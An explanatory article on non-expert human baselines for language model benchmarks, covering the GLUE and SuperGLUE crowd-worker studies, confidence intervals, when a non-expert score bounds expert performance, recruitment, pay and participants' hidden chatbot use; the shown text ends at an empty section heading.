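# Non-expert human baselines for language model benchmarks

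## What a non-expert human baseline is and where the practice began

A non-expert human baseline is the score that people without professional or graduate training in a subject get on an AI benchmark. Researchers report it alongside language models' scores to show whether a model does better or worse than ordinary people. The people are often crowd workers, who do small paid jobs through an online platform. Some baselines use only five people, while for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle environments, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded 486 members of the general public, whom it had not selected for any training or skill. Many benchmarks have no human score. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks of questions about images and found no human score in 52 of them.

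A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with an answer key. In a typical item from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the reader reads that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and has to pick the cause, either that the sun was rising or that somebody had cut the grass. The most common score is accuracy, the proportion of items that a model or a person gets right.

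An accuracy of 60% means little on its own. Guessing scores 50% on average when questions have two options and 25% when they have four. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so 100% may be out of reach. Some questions are also much harder for people than others. In *MANBench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave questions that combine pictures and text to 575 people in China. The participants averaged 82% when choosing the missing corner of an image and 37% on questions that required factual knowledge. A model that scored 60% on both would be far behind the average participant on the first kind of question and far ahead on the second. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) therefore propose, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, that evaluators always test a large human sample on the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.

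### Four meanings of "human performance"

Researchers use "human baseline" to mean the average score of untrained people, the score of several people's combined answers, the average score of experts, or the best individual score. These scores can differ widely even on the same set of questions.

A small early example comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark in which the reader picks the most likely continuation of a video caption. On the same 100 questions, a single crowd worker scored 82.8%, an "expert" (the paper's first author) scored 85%, and the majority vote of five crowd workers scored 88%. Untrained people therefore scored below the expert individually but above the expert as a group. Voting helps because it removes mistakes that only one or two of the five workers make, though it doesn't remove those that most of them share.

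A looser way of combining people is to count a task as solved if at least two of them solve it. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies, reports that the same participants scored 69% on average and 96% under the two-person rule. The organisers of the ARC Prize applied that rule when they built their second set of puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten non-expert testers attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. This is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, which is what the rule is meant to establish, but it does not mean that a typical person scores 100%.

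Expert performance is the average score that qualified practitioners of the subject would get on the same questions under stated conditions. Even when the participants are highly able, the human baseline depends on how their results are combined. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which eight mixed teams of strong undergraduates and subject specialists worked on 23 hard mathematics problems for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, which later models have far surpassed, solved 22%, so it was above the human baseline by the first measure and below it by the second.

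The best individual is the standard people remember from chess. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) points out that IBM's Deep Blue had to face Garry Kasparov and IBM's Watson had to face two *Jeopardy!* champions, while language researchers tend to estimate their human baseline vaguely and then treat it as a level that a system simply has to beat. On *MANBench*, the average participant scored 62.3% and the "best" human 90.9%. The second figure equals, to the second decimal, the weighted average of the best scores on the benchmark's nine tasks, so it may well combine several people's results rather than describe one person. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, likewise uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline, with at least two experts trying each.

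### The GLUE study of 2019

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), a short paper, did much to establish the practice of publishing a cheap non-expert score as a deliberately low estimate of human performance. Models passed its human scores within weeks, but later benchmark authors have copied its procedure and vocabulary.

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences. In about a year, the best average score rose from 70.0 to 83.9. Human scores existed for some tasks, but different teams had collected them in different ways, so Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on all nine with one method.

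Crowd workers hired through a platform named Hybrid first read brief instructions for each task and answered 20 practice examples, with a button that revealed the correct labels. Anyone who scored below 65% on the practice examples could not continue. This threshold was deliberately low, and it could hardly have been strict anyway, since workers could look at the labels and then change their answers. Practice paid $7.60 an hour on average, and the main work paid about $17.

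The researchers then drew 500 items at random from each task's test set, or 145 for the smallest task, and had five workers answer each item. They took the majority vote as the human answer, except in the similarity-rating task, where they averaged the five ratings. In the one task with three possible labels, about 2% of items ended in a tie, which they settled by choosing the label that was more common in the development data. The best model at the time was BigBird, a variant of Google's language model BERT.

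| Task | What has to be decided | Measure | Crowd workers | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | Matthews correlation × 100 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | What sentiment does it express? | Accuracy | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences paraphrase each other? | Accuracy / F1 | 80.8 / 86.3 | 88.2 / 91.1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | Two correlations × 100 | 92.7 / 92.6 | 89.5 / 89.0 |
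| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | Accuracy / F1 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.6 / 72.7 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Accuracy on two test sets | 92.0 / 92.8 | 87.9 / 87.4 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | Accuracy | 91.2 | 95.8 (revised test set) |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | Accuracy | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | What does the pronoun refer to? | Accuracy | 95.9 | 65.1 |
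| Average | | | 87.1 | 83.9 |

The crowd workers outscored BigBird on six of the nine tasks, and their average across all nine was 3.2 points higher. That lead comes entirely from WNLI, where a gap of 30.8 points adds 3.4 points to the difference between the averages. WNLI has only 634 training examples, and no model had yet done better on it than always giving the most common answer. Without WNLI, the crowd workers average 85.9 and BigBird 86.2. An overall "human performance" figure can therefore depend on a single task, and the average does not show this.

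The worst human result was on QQP, which consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora. BERT and BigBird both beat the workers by more than 12 points on F1, a score that combines the share of true duplicates someone finds with the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates. Nangia and Bowman did not think people were that bad at telling whether two questions ask the same thing. They had no access to the guidelines behind the original labels and could not work out a simple rule from the data. In the sample they print, a question about preparing for a job interview and one about preparing for one's *first* job interview count as duplicates. A question about which European countries give Indian citizens mostly free university education and one about which countries give Indian students free education do not. The models could learn these labelling patterns from 364,000 labelled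 pairs, while the workers had only 20.

Two checks support this reading. On the pairs where all five workers agreed, their F1 score rose from 59.5 to 74.1, while BERT's rose only from 72.1 to 78.0, so most of the gap closed. Pairs with full agreement are easier for both the workers and BERT, so the workers' gain has to be compared with BERT's. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 500 pairs, its score fell to 51.2, below the workers' score.

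The study comes closest to comparing crowd workers with experts on CoLA, the acceptability task. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, had taken its sentences from linguistics books and articles and asked five linguistics PhD students to judge 200 of them. The students' majority vote scored 71.3, against 66.4 for the crowd workers. These scores are Matthews correlations, which GLUE multiplies by 100. The Matthews correlation measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no judgements agree, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated judgements. The students' vote matched the answer key on 87% of the sentences. Nangia and Bowman attribute the 4.9-point difference to expertise, which is plausible, and both scores came from votes by groups of five. However, the students and crowd workers judged different sentences, so some of the difference may be due to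 chance.

### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when only a sample is tested. The crowd workers scored 93.6% on 500 items of RTE, and another random 500 would have given a slightly different figure. The simplest calculation, which appears in NIST's *New Report*, an announcement by the US standards agency, divides the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. When each item is either right or wrong and the proportion right is *p*, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For RTE it is about 0.245, and dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. For WNLI, with 145 items, the standard error is 1.6 points.

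The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, here from 91.5% to 95.7%. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. One of the most common misreadings, according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, is that one particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. An interval also covers only the sources of chance variation included in its calculation. The RTE interval accounts for chance in which items were sampled, but not in which workers answered them.

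### What "conservative" meant

In their paper's subtitle, Nangia and Bowman call their figure a "conservative estimate" of human performance. "Conservative" refers to the workers and their preparation, not to the interval above. The workers were not experts, they learned each task from a short page of instructions and 20 examples, and there were few safeguards against careless work. Linguistics students had done better on CoLA. Nangia and Bowman therefore assumed that better-prepared people would score higher than 87.1, which made the figure a lower bound that expert performance should equal or exceed. That assumption holds only under certain conditions. On QQP, the bound may be correct but of little use, because it is so low that a model can exceed it by learning Quora's labelling habits.

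A low estimate was a sensible choice for Nangia and Bowman, who wanted to know how much room for improvement GLUE still offered. If hurried, lightly trained people beat the best model on a task, the model has room to improve, and finding better people would only widen the gap. But a model that passes a low estimate of human ability may still fall well short of what people can do, and the estimate alone cannot show whether it does. Nangia and Bowman nevertheless concluded that the remaining room was "quite limited", based on the small gaps and the pace of progress. If their estimate was a lower bound on human performance, though, the 3.2-point gap was the least room there could be.

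Nangia and Bowman's scores for the models date from May 24, 2019. Wang and colleagues report that by early July a model had reached 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above the human estimate. In the same months, other researchers found a way to generate extra training data for WNLI, and the best score on that task rose from 65.1 to 90.4, which added 2.8 points to the nine-task average. Wang and colleagues, who included Nangia and Bowman, kept the qualifier when they wrote that models had surpassed "non-expert humans". They also released SuperGLUE, a harder replacement with a human baseline for every task. By the time Declerck and colleagues looked at the GLUE leaderboard for their 2023 critique, the human baseline ranked 23rd.

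## When a non-expert score is a lower bound on expert performance

A non-expert score is a lower bound on expert performance only if experts do at least as well as non-experts. This assumption can be written as *N* ≤ *E*, where *N* is the average score that all non-experts of a given kind would get on a benchmark's items, and *E* is expert performance on the same items under the same conditions. The assumption is usually sensible, since people who have studied a subject for years ought to know more of the answers, but a study that tests only non-experts provides no evidence for it.

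### The bound and the confidence interval

Researchers can only estimate *N* from a few people. The lower limit of the confidence interval around that estimate is easy to mistake for the lower bound on expert performance.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark about faults in industrial equipment. Each question lists the conditions that triggered an alarm and offers four explanations. For the human baseline, nine engineering practitioners, none of them certified in fault detection, answered 40 questions and averaged 45.0%, with individual scores from 25.0% to 67.5%. Given that spread, a 95% interval for the average of such practitioners on these questions is about 35% to 55%.

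The lower limit of 35% accounts for chance in which nine people took part, but not for the possibility that certified specialists would score lower than practitioners. Testing 900 practitioners would narrow the interval to less than a percentage point on either side, but it would provide no more information about specialists.

Based on the interval, *N* is very probably above 35%. If *E* is at least *N*, then *E* is very probably above 35% too. People usually quote the measured average, here 45%, as the bound, but by chance it could be higher than *N* and even higher than *E*.

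### What a model's score implies about experts

Now add a model whose true score on the items is *M*. The distance between the experts and the model has two parts:

*E* − *M* = (*E* − *N*) + (*N* − *M*)

The experts' lead over the model, *E* − *M*, is the expert gap, *E* − *N*, plus the non-experts' lead over the model, *N* − *M*. If experts score at least as high as non-experts, the expert gap is zero or more, so a model that scores below the non-experts is below the experts by at least as much. When the model scores above the non-experts, whether it also beats the experts depends on the size of the expert gap, which nobody has measured. A model 15 points ahead of non-experts would be 10 points ahead of experts if the expert gap were 5 points, and 25 points behind them if it were 40.

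The same asymmetry applies to confidence intervals. Because *E* is at least *N*, the model's lead over experts can't be larger than its lead over non-experts. If the interval for its lead over non-experts runs from −4 to +5 points, the model is probably no more than 5 points ahead of experts either, but it could trail them by far more than 4 points.

The table below gives the strongest claim each result supports. "Reliably" means the 95% interval for the difference between the two scores excludes zero.

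| Result | Strongest sentence it supports | Does it rely on *N* ≤ *E*? |
|---|---|---|
| Model reliably below the non-expert score | The model does worse than non-experts like these, and therefore worse than experts. | Yes, for the part about experts |
| No reliable difference | The study found no clear difference between the model and non-experts like these. | No |
| Model reliably above the non-expert score | The model does better than non-experts like these, on these questions and under these conditions. | No |
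| Model reliably above a measured expert score as well | The model does better than the average expert of the kind tested, on these questions and under these conditions. | No, because the study has data on experts |

When the interval for the difference between the model's and the people's scores includes zero, it is evidence that the scores are close only if it is narrow. An interval from −1 to +1 points is narrow enough, but with one from −20 to +20 points, the difference could still be large.

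*DiagnosticIQ* gave 29 models the same 40 questions that the practitioners answered. Six models scored significantly above the practitioners' average. Seven had a higher raw score than the best practitioner, but none scored significantly higher. The researchers concluded that the leading models outperform the practitioners on their panel, but declined to claim that models match certified specialists, whom they had not tested. Even the narrower conclusion is slightly overstated, because their significance test treated the practitioners' average of 45.0% as exact, although an average of nine people's scores is uncertain by about ten points in each direction.

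### Headroom and superiority

The bound works well for claims about headroom, the room a model has left to improve, which is what Nangia and Bowman wanted it for. A low human score can understate headroom, so the estimate is conservative. Claims that a model has overtaken people need more caution, because a hurried or badly paid sample can lower the human score and make it easier for the model to beat.

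In safety testing, a low human score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, warns that if researchers do not get people's best performance, the baseline may be artificially low and the model's risk overstated. Its suggested remedies include extra time, suitable tools and financial rewards. A regulator may well prefer overstating a risk to missing one, but that preference is not evidence that the model is better than experts.

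### Groups of non-experts and single experts

The premise *N* ≤ *E* compares the average non-expert with the average expert. Many baselines, including the one for GLUE, are instead majority-vote scores, and a group of non-experts voting together can beat a single expert even when the premise is true.

*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) provides a large example from medical diagnosis, in which people sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven categories on a training website. Experts, defined as people with more than ten years' experience of examining skin through a dermatoscope, were right 68.4% of the time, and everyone else averaged 58.6%. When the researchers drew eight non-experts' answers at random for each image and took the most common one, accuracy rose to 68.5%, about the same as that of individual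 experts. The non-experts were not ordinary members of the public, however, as 44% of the people who registered on the site were board-certified dermatologists.

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli et al., 2019) found a larger effect with a different way of combining answers. Doctors and medical students each wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses for a teaching case, and an answer counted as correct if the intended diagnosis was in the top three. On 166 cases, specialists working in their own field were right 66.3% of the time, and individuals from other fields 63.9%. The researchers then merged lists from people outside the field, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top. Merged lists from two people were right 77.7% of the time, and lists from nine people 85.5%.

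A single specialist would score about 19 points below the group's 85.5%, so that score is not a lower bound on what a specialist would score. A group's score should be compared with that of a group of experts.

### Items selected by people's answers

Benchmark authors sometimes test questions on non-experts and keep only those that everyone answers correctly. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *HumanSightBench* for 2,876 questions about images, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three ordinary adults had to answer each question independently and correctly. The researchers describe solvability as "a requirement for each item, rather than an aggregate baseline", and report no human score from those answers.

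If a benchmark keeps only the questions that all of its non-expert testers answered correctly, their score should not be used as a human baseline, because it is 100% by construction. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions and three testers, and any adult has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. All three testers will be right on about 512 questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). They have a perfect score on those 512, but a new group of adults would still average 80%. Experts who averaged 95% would appear to be worse than the non-experts, because the questions were chosen using the testers' answers and not the experts'.

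Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers the models' scores relative to people's. A fair human baseline for such a benchmark must come from people who played no part in selecting its questions.

*ARC-AGI-3* again applies the looser two-person rule, with ten members of the public trying each environment. It also uses human results to judge how efficiently a model plays. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took and uses someone near the middle as the standard, such as the third of four or five finishers. This standard is useful for comparing efficiency, but it is higher than what the average participant achieved because the ranking leaves out people who never finished the level.

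Question selection can also lower the non-expert score, *N*. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, favours those that non-experts get wrong, so the gap between experts and non-experts is larger than it would be on a random sample of questions from the same subjects.

### Hidden use of AI

If participants secretly ask a chatbot for answers, the measured score reflects a mixture of their knowledge and the chatbot's, and is no longer an estimate of *N*. Suppose honest participants average 60% and those who copy average 95%. If 9% of participants copy, the measured average is about 63%. If 80% copy, it is 88%, and a researcher who compares it with a model's score is mostly comparing one model with another. The measured average could easily be higher than *E*.

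Both percentages come from recent studies of online surveys. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers 928 people recruited through Prolific between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted text that their recorded keystrokes could not have produced, and these participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025. Using signs such as pasted text, they estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific used a chatbot for written answers, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used one.

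Most benchmark baselines use multiple-choice questions. This kind of detection works less well on them, because a participant can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and click the matching option without typing or pasting anything.

### Errors in the answer key

When the answer key is wrong, a non-expert who gives the same wrong answer scores higher on that question than an expert who answers correctly.

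Errors in the answer key can reverse the order of the two groups on an easy test. For example, the key to a 100-question test might list a popular misconception as the right answer to ten questions. If experts answer 95% of the other 90 questions correctly and never choose the misconception, they score 85.5%. If non-experts answer 90% of those 90 correctly and choose the misconception on six of the ten, they score 87%. *N* is then greater than *E* even though the experts know more.

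It can be hard to tell from non-experts' answers alone whether an answer key is wrong. On 12 of the 40 questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, none of the nine practitioners gave the answer in the key, although the specialists who wrote the underlying rules had rated those questions as entry-level. Blind guessing would produce about three such questions, so either something drew the practitioners towards wrong answers or some of the answers in the key are wrong. The researchers favour the explanation that the questions require specialist knowledge. Certified specialists who had not written the rules could check this by answering the same 12 questions.

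Some answer keys contain errors because the outcome was uncertain. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and records which version leads more of them to buy something or sign up. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether a language model could pick the winners from screenshots, using a marketing agency's library of past tests. Of the 336 recorded winners that Dooskin checked, 148 came from tests without a statistically significant difference, so those versions may have been ahead by luck.

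Dooskin suspects that the agency's labels and the model's choices reflect the same popular beliefs about web design. The evidence is that the model agreed slightly more with the full set of labels than with the statistically significant ones. But the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When expertise adds little or nothing

Dooskin also tested people, this time using only A/B tests with significant results. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience running such tests each judged 50 pairs of screenshots. The original page had won in 25 pairs and the new version in the other 25, so guessing would average 50%. The practitioners scored 48.5%. The 95% interval, converted to accuracy, runs from about 38% to 58%, so they may have had a little skill that the study was too small to detect. Their majority vote was right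 on 24 of the 50 pairs.

The practitioners agreed with one another much more than with the outcomes. Dooskin calculates that the 15 of them provided about as much independent information as 1.8 people, because their errors overlapped so much. The paper comes from Squoosh, a company whose product judges web pages, and it acknowledges the conflict of interest. Dooskin also cites an earlier survey in which more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 correct answers out of 8, and nobody won the prize offered for getting six right.

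These results suggest that expertise may not help on this task. Dooskin tested no novices, so the results do not show that novices do better. If novices also scored about 50%, *N* and *E* would be roughly equal, and beating either group would only mean beating chance.

Job experience is not always a good sign of expertise, either. The four *DiagnosticIQ* practitioners who reported direct experience with the most common types of equipment averaged 41.9%, slightly below the average for the whole panel. The best score came from someone who claimed only "basic familiarity". With nine people this could easily be chance, but it is a reason to measure experts' scores on the benchmark's items rather than infer them from job titles.

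Experts do outperform non-experts on some other prediction tasks. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to forecast what share of survey respondents would support higher spending on schools. The true figure was 77%. The average forecast was 65% among 127 economics professors and 47% among about 1,000 members of the public. Another group from the public forecast only 53% on average, even after learning that 78% had supported an increase in a similar survey in 2019. The professors' advantage had little to do with whether they specialised in the economics of education, so it may reflect general skill at forecasting. Researchers therefore have to check whether the premise holds for the particular task, because predicting an experiment's result is too broad a category.

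On some tasks expertise can't help much because non-experts already get nearly everything right. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) tested people and models on frames from short videos. For example, someone pours water into a glass of a different shape, and the viewer has to decide whether the amount has changed. It has changed in half of the videos, so always answering "the same" is right only half the time.

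Luo and colleagues recruited seven ordinary participants and excluded one who had answered a run of questions at chance level. The other six averaged 98.35% on 864 questions. The study's 112 models scored between about 20% and 69%, where guessing would give 33.3%. Excluding the seventh person raised the human score, but not by enough to change the comparison with the models. Even if that person had guessed at every question, the average for all seven would have been about 89%.

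Experts cannot score above 100%, so if 98.35% is close to the true *N*, the expert gap on the conservation test is at most 1.65 points. Comparing a model with non-experts on this test is therefore almost the same as comparing it with experts. The best model in the study scored at least 29 points below both groups, and a model that scored 99% would be at most one point below any expert. On *DiagnosticIQ*, where practitioners averaged 45.0%, the expert gap could be as large as 55 points.

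## Recruiting, training and paying the evaluators

A benchmark has no single non-expert score, because *N* depends on whom researchers test and how they prepare them. Anyone running a baseline therefore needs to know whether each choice raises or lowers the score.

### Whose performance the score represents

"Human performance" could mean the performance of all adults, of people with a degree, or of careful readers who have practised the task. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). They want the baseline to cover the full range of human ability, so they sample widely. They set a minimum level of education because they also want to know how AI systems will do in real situations, which call for knowledge that people mostly acquire by adulthood and through schooling.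 They would then report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms.

Excluding people with less schooling probably raises the score above that of all adults. A representative sample of 1,000 adults will also include some specialists, such as a few nurses and doctors, who will raise the average on medical questions. That average is a baseline for the general public, and it becomes a non-expert baseline only if researchers remove the specialists or report their scores separately.

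Some benchmarks use a narrower population. In *GAIN* (2026), people and models decide whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the matter. *GAIN* recruited crowd workers aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. This is a legitimate choice, but it means the score represents experienced workers rather than adults in general.

### Crowd platforms, students and colleagues

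The sampling frame, the set of people researchers can recruit, rarely matches the population they have in mind. People on crowd platforms have chosen to sign up, and many are well educated. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study of automated decisions, 67% of the American participants recruited through Prolific had an associate degree or higher, and 23% had a master's degree or doctorate. Other samples might differ, but one like this would probably outperform the average adult on reading and general knowledge.

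The hour at which a study opens can affect who takes part. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada without setting quotas. British residents made up 71% of the sample but about 32% of the platform's active workers in those countries, partly because the survey opened during the British morning. Quotas for country, age, sex and education prevent this kind of imbalance, but they can't remove the differences between volunteers and people who never join a platform.

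Students are easy to find, but they are used to taking tests and will probably outscore the average adult on exam-like questions. Colleagues are a worse choice. They may know how benchmark authors write wrong options or what a label means in their field, and those who watched the items being built may remember the answers, all of which tends to raise the score. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter et al., 2022) advises against testing members of the research team at all, because they bring their own ideas of how to do the task. The "expert" score for *SWAG* came from the paper's first author, which goes against this advice. The *GAIN* researchers followed it by recruiting people who had not helped check the items.

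### Checking that people are non-experts

Self-ratings of expertise are unreliable, so it is better to ask people what they studied, to what level, and what jobs they have held, and then apply a written rule. For a law benchmark, the rule might exclude anyone who has a law degree or has done paid legal work, which lowers the baseline score.

People have a reason to give whatever answers will get them into a paid study. Natalia Pinzón, who researches survey integrity, told Retraction Watch in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that people are motivated to take part even when they don't meet the criteria. One remedy is to pay a large group to fill in a short background questionnaire that doesn't reveal which answers qualify, then later invite those who do qualify to the main study. In *Mission Possible*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues recommend two-stage recruitment of this general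 kind to improve data quality.

Using a subject quiz to screen out experts can distort the baseline. If researchers reject everyone who does well on a chemistry quiz and then give the rest a chemistry benchmark, they have selected people for low scores. They can still use a quiz to describe the sample, as long as they don't use it to decide who takes part.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a report to state how many human participants there were, what qualifications they had and how researchers recruited them. The report must also disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample.

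### Practice and admission in SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE is a good example of how training and admission work together. Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four of its eight tasks from earlier papers and collected the other four themselves on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with a procedure modelled on the one for GLUE:

1. Workers read short instructions, with a link to answers to common questions, and labelled up to 30 practice examples. After each answer they could press a button that revealed the correct label.
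2. Workers who had completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median of all workers in practice could go on to the main work.
3. The researchers drew 100 items at random from the task's test set, except for the pronoun task, where they used the whole set of 146.
4. Five workers answered each item, and the majority vote became the human answer.
5. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour in both phases, according to an estimate from the website TurkerView.

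Practice raises people's scores, and some tasks require it. In one SuperGLUE task, workers judged how firmly a speaker believes a statement, on a seven-point scale that the researchers then collapsed into three labels. Nobody could guess the boundaries between those labels without seeing examples. But practice also teaches people the patterns in a particular answer key, which most readers would not call ability. If the model sees no examples, giving people 30 makes the comparison uneven. Burnell and colleagues would give people and the model the same examples, if any.

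Because of the median cut-off, the score reflects a better-than-average group of workers. Suppose workers' true accuracy on a task averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers could identify the better half perfectly, that half would average about 88%. A practice test is less precise because some weaker workers get lucky. With 30 practice examples, the workers who pass would average about 86%, and with only five, about 83%. In each case, the score would overstate the average worker's accuracy by several points, even before any gain from majority voting.

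As in GLUE, workers could also change their practice answer after seeing the correct label, so the filter may have selected for willingness to copy as well as for skill.

A filter like this is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well attentive, practised people can do. The researchers should then describe the result as the score of workers who passed a screening test, and report how many failed it. The score can't be used as the representative adult baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose, because that baseline must include the people whom a median cut-off removes.

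Wang and colleagues also left out whole tasks on which training crowd workers had not worked well. Workers did poorly at spotting insincere questions from Quora, for instance, with an F1 score of 66.7 against BERT's 67.2. On a set of tricky paraphrases, workers reached 84% accuracy and BERT 91.9%. Dropping such tasks made sense for a benchmark meant to leave models room to improve, but it also raised people's average relative to the models', as selecting individual questions can. The researchers acknowledged that their human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how engaged the workers were.

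### Excluding careless participants

Participants who make little effort lower the overall score. For example, if attentive people average 80% on a test with four options per question, but a fifth of the participants click at random and average 25%, the overall score falls to 69%.

Researchers find these people by adding attention checks, such as a question whose text tells the reader to pick a particular option. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios of this kind among the real ones. Cowley and colleagues also recommend "gold standard" trials, easy questions with a clear answer. In their own study, people learned to recognise unfamiliar computer-generated objects. About 10% of the trials were either attention checks or gold standard trials, and 134 participants remained after quality control.

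Someone clicking at random has a one in four chance of passing an attention check with four options, and a one in sixteen chance of passing two. Attention checks also miss people who read every instruction but give up quickly on hard questions, and they exclude a few honest participants who were briefly distracted.

Excluding participants raises the human score, so researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any results. They should base it on the checks rather than on benchmark scores, because some people who score badly tried hard and found the questions difficult. Researchers who have already excluded people for low benchmark scores can publish the average with and without them. Gold-standard trials should not count towards the human score, because they are easy by design.

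### Pay

SuperGLUE paid $23.75 an hour, well above the roughly $17 that GLUE paid for its main work and the roughly $15 that Cowley and colleagues paid. At SuperGLUE's rate, a task with 100 items and five workers per item costs about $100 in wages if each answer takes 30 seconds, plus platform fees, so trying to save money on a baseline of that size makes little sense.

Better pay should raise effort and so the score, but the form of payment matters too. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so workers earn more per hour if they hurry. Cowley and colleagues timed the tasks in a pilot and set the payment so that slower workers would still earn a fair wage. A bonus for correct answers encourages workers to take care, but also to look the answers up. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants were more likely to use ChatGPT in studies that paid more, even after adjusting for a study's length.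 This is only a correlation, as better-paid studies may ask harder questions, but it means that generous pay alone won't stop people from cheating.

### How many participants use AI

Recent estimates of AI use by online participants range from 1% to 84%. Sehgal and colleagues made the most direct estimate by persuading 408 Prolific workers to share their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies. They matched the chats to the studies by time and used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. The model's labels matched a human's on 88 of 100 submissions.

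Other researchers have inferred AI use from behaviour. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) recorded who copied or pasted text during a pilot study. The Prolific-funded study that Retraction Watch describes used Prolific's own detector to look for AI agents (programs that complete a whole survey without a person).

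| Source | Participants | What counted as AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, shared histories | 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, 712,930 submissions, December 2022 to February 2026 | ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1.0% of submissions; 68.4% of people at least once |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | 504 people on Prolific, July 2026 | Said they had ever used AI to help with a study | 11.3% of people |
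| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | 928 people on Prolific, May to July 2025 | Recorded keystrokes could not have produced the text | About 9% of people |
| Xu and Malkin, standard survey | 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, July and August 2025 | Suspicious copying and pasting, or own admission | 8% on Prolific; 83.7% on Mechanical Turk |
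| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | People on Prolific | Any copying or pasting on one page | 45% of people |
| Retraction Watch | About 4,800 responses from 12 companies and 400 from Mechanical Turk | Flagged by Prolific's detector | Under 1%; about 16% on Mechanical Turk |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The 1% is a share of submissions, and the result for the same people is very different when the measure is whether they have ever used ChatGPT in a study. The 45% is best read as an upper limit, because people copy and paste for other reasons, such as looking up a word. But the difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is too large for definitions to explain, and it appears in both studies that compared them.

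The 1% figure is not a safe estimate for a benchmark. It averages over more than 127,000 studies, and many of those asked for opinions. Benchmark questions have right answers that a chatbot can supply. In about half of the assisted submissions, participants had used ChatGPT for knowledge, reading comprehension or reasoning. The estimate also excludes other chatbots, which three quarters of the participants used at least monthly. But Sehgal and colleagues studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than other workers.

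AI use was also very uneven. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions. In a small baseline, one such user can change the result. If honest evaluators score 60% and copiers score 95%, as in the earlier example, one copier among five evaluators raises the average to 67%.

Using AI may not always raise participants' scores. Those caught using it in the keystroke study outperformed the others, but Xu and Malkin found the opposite on a multiple-choice comprehension question. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although all the chatbots they tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the result may reflect the platform's other problems as much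 as AI use.

### What the detection methods catch

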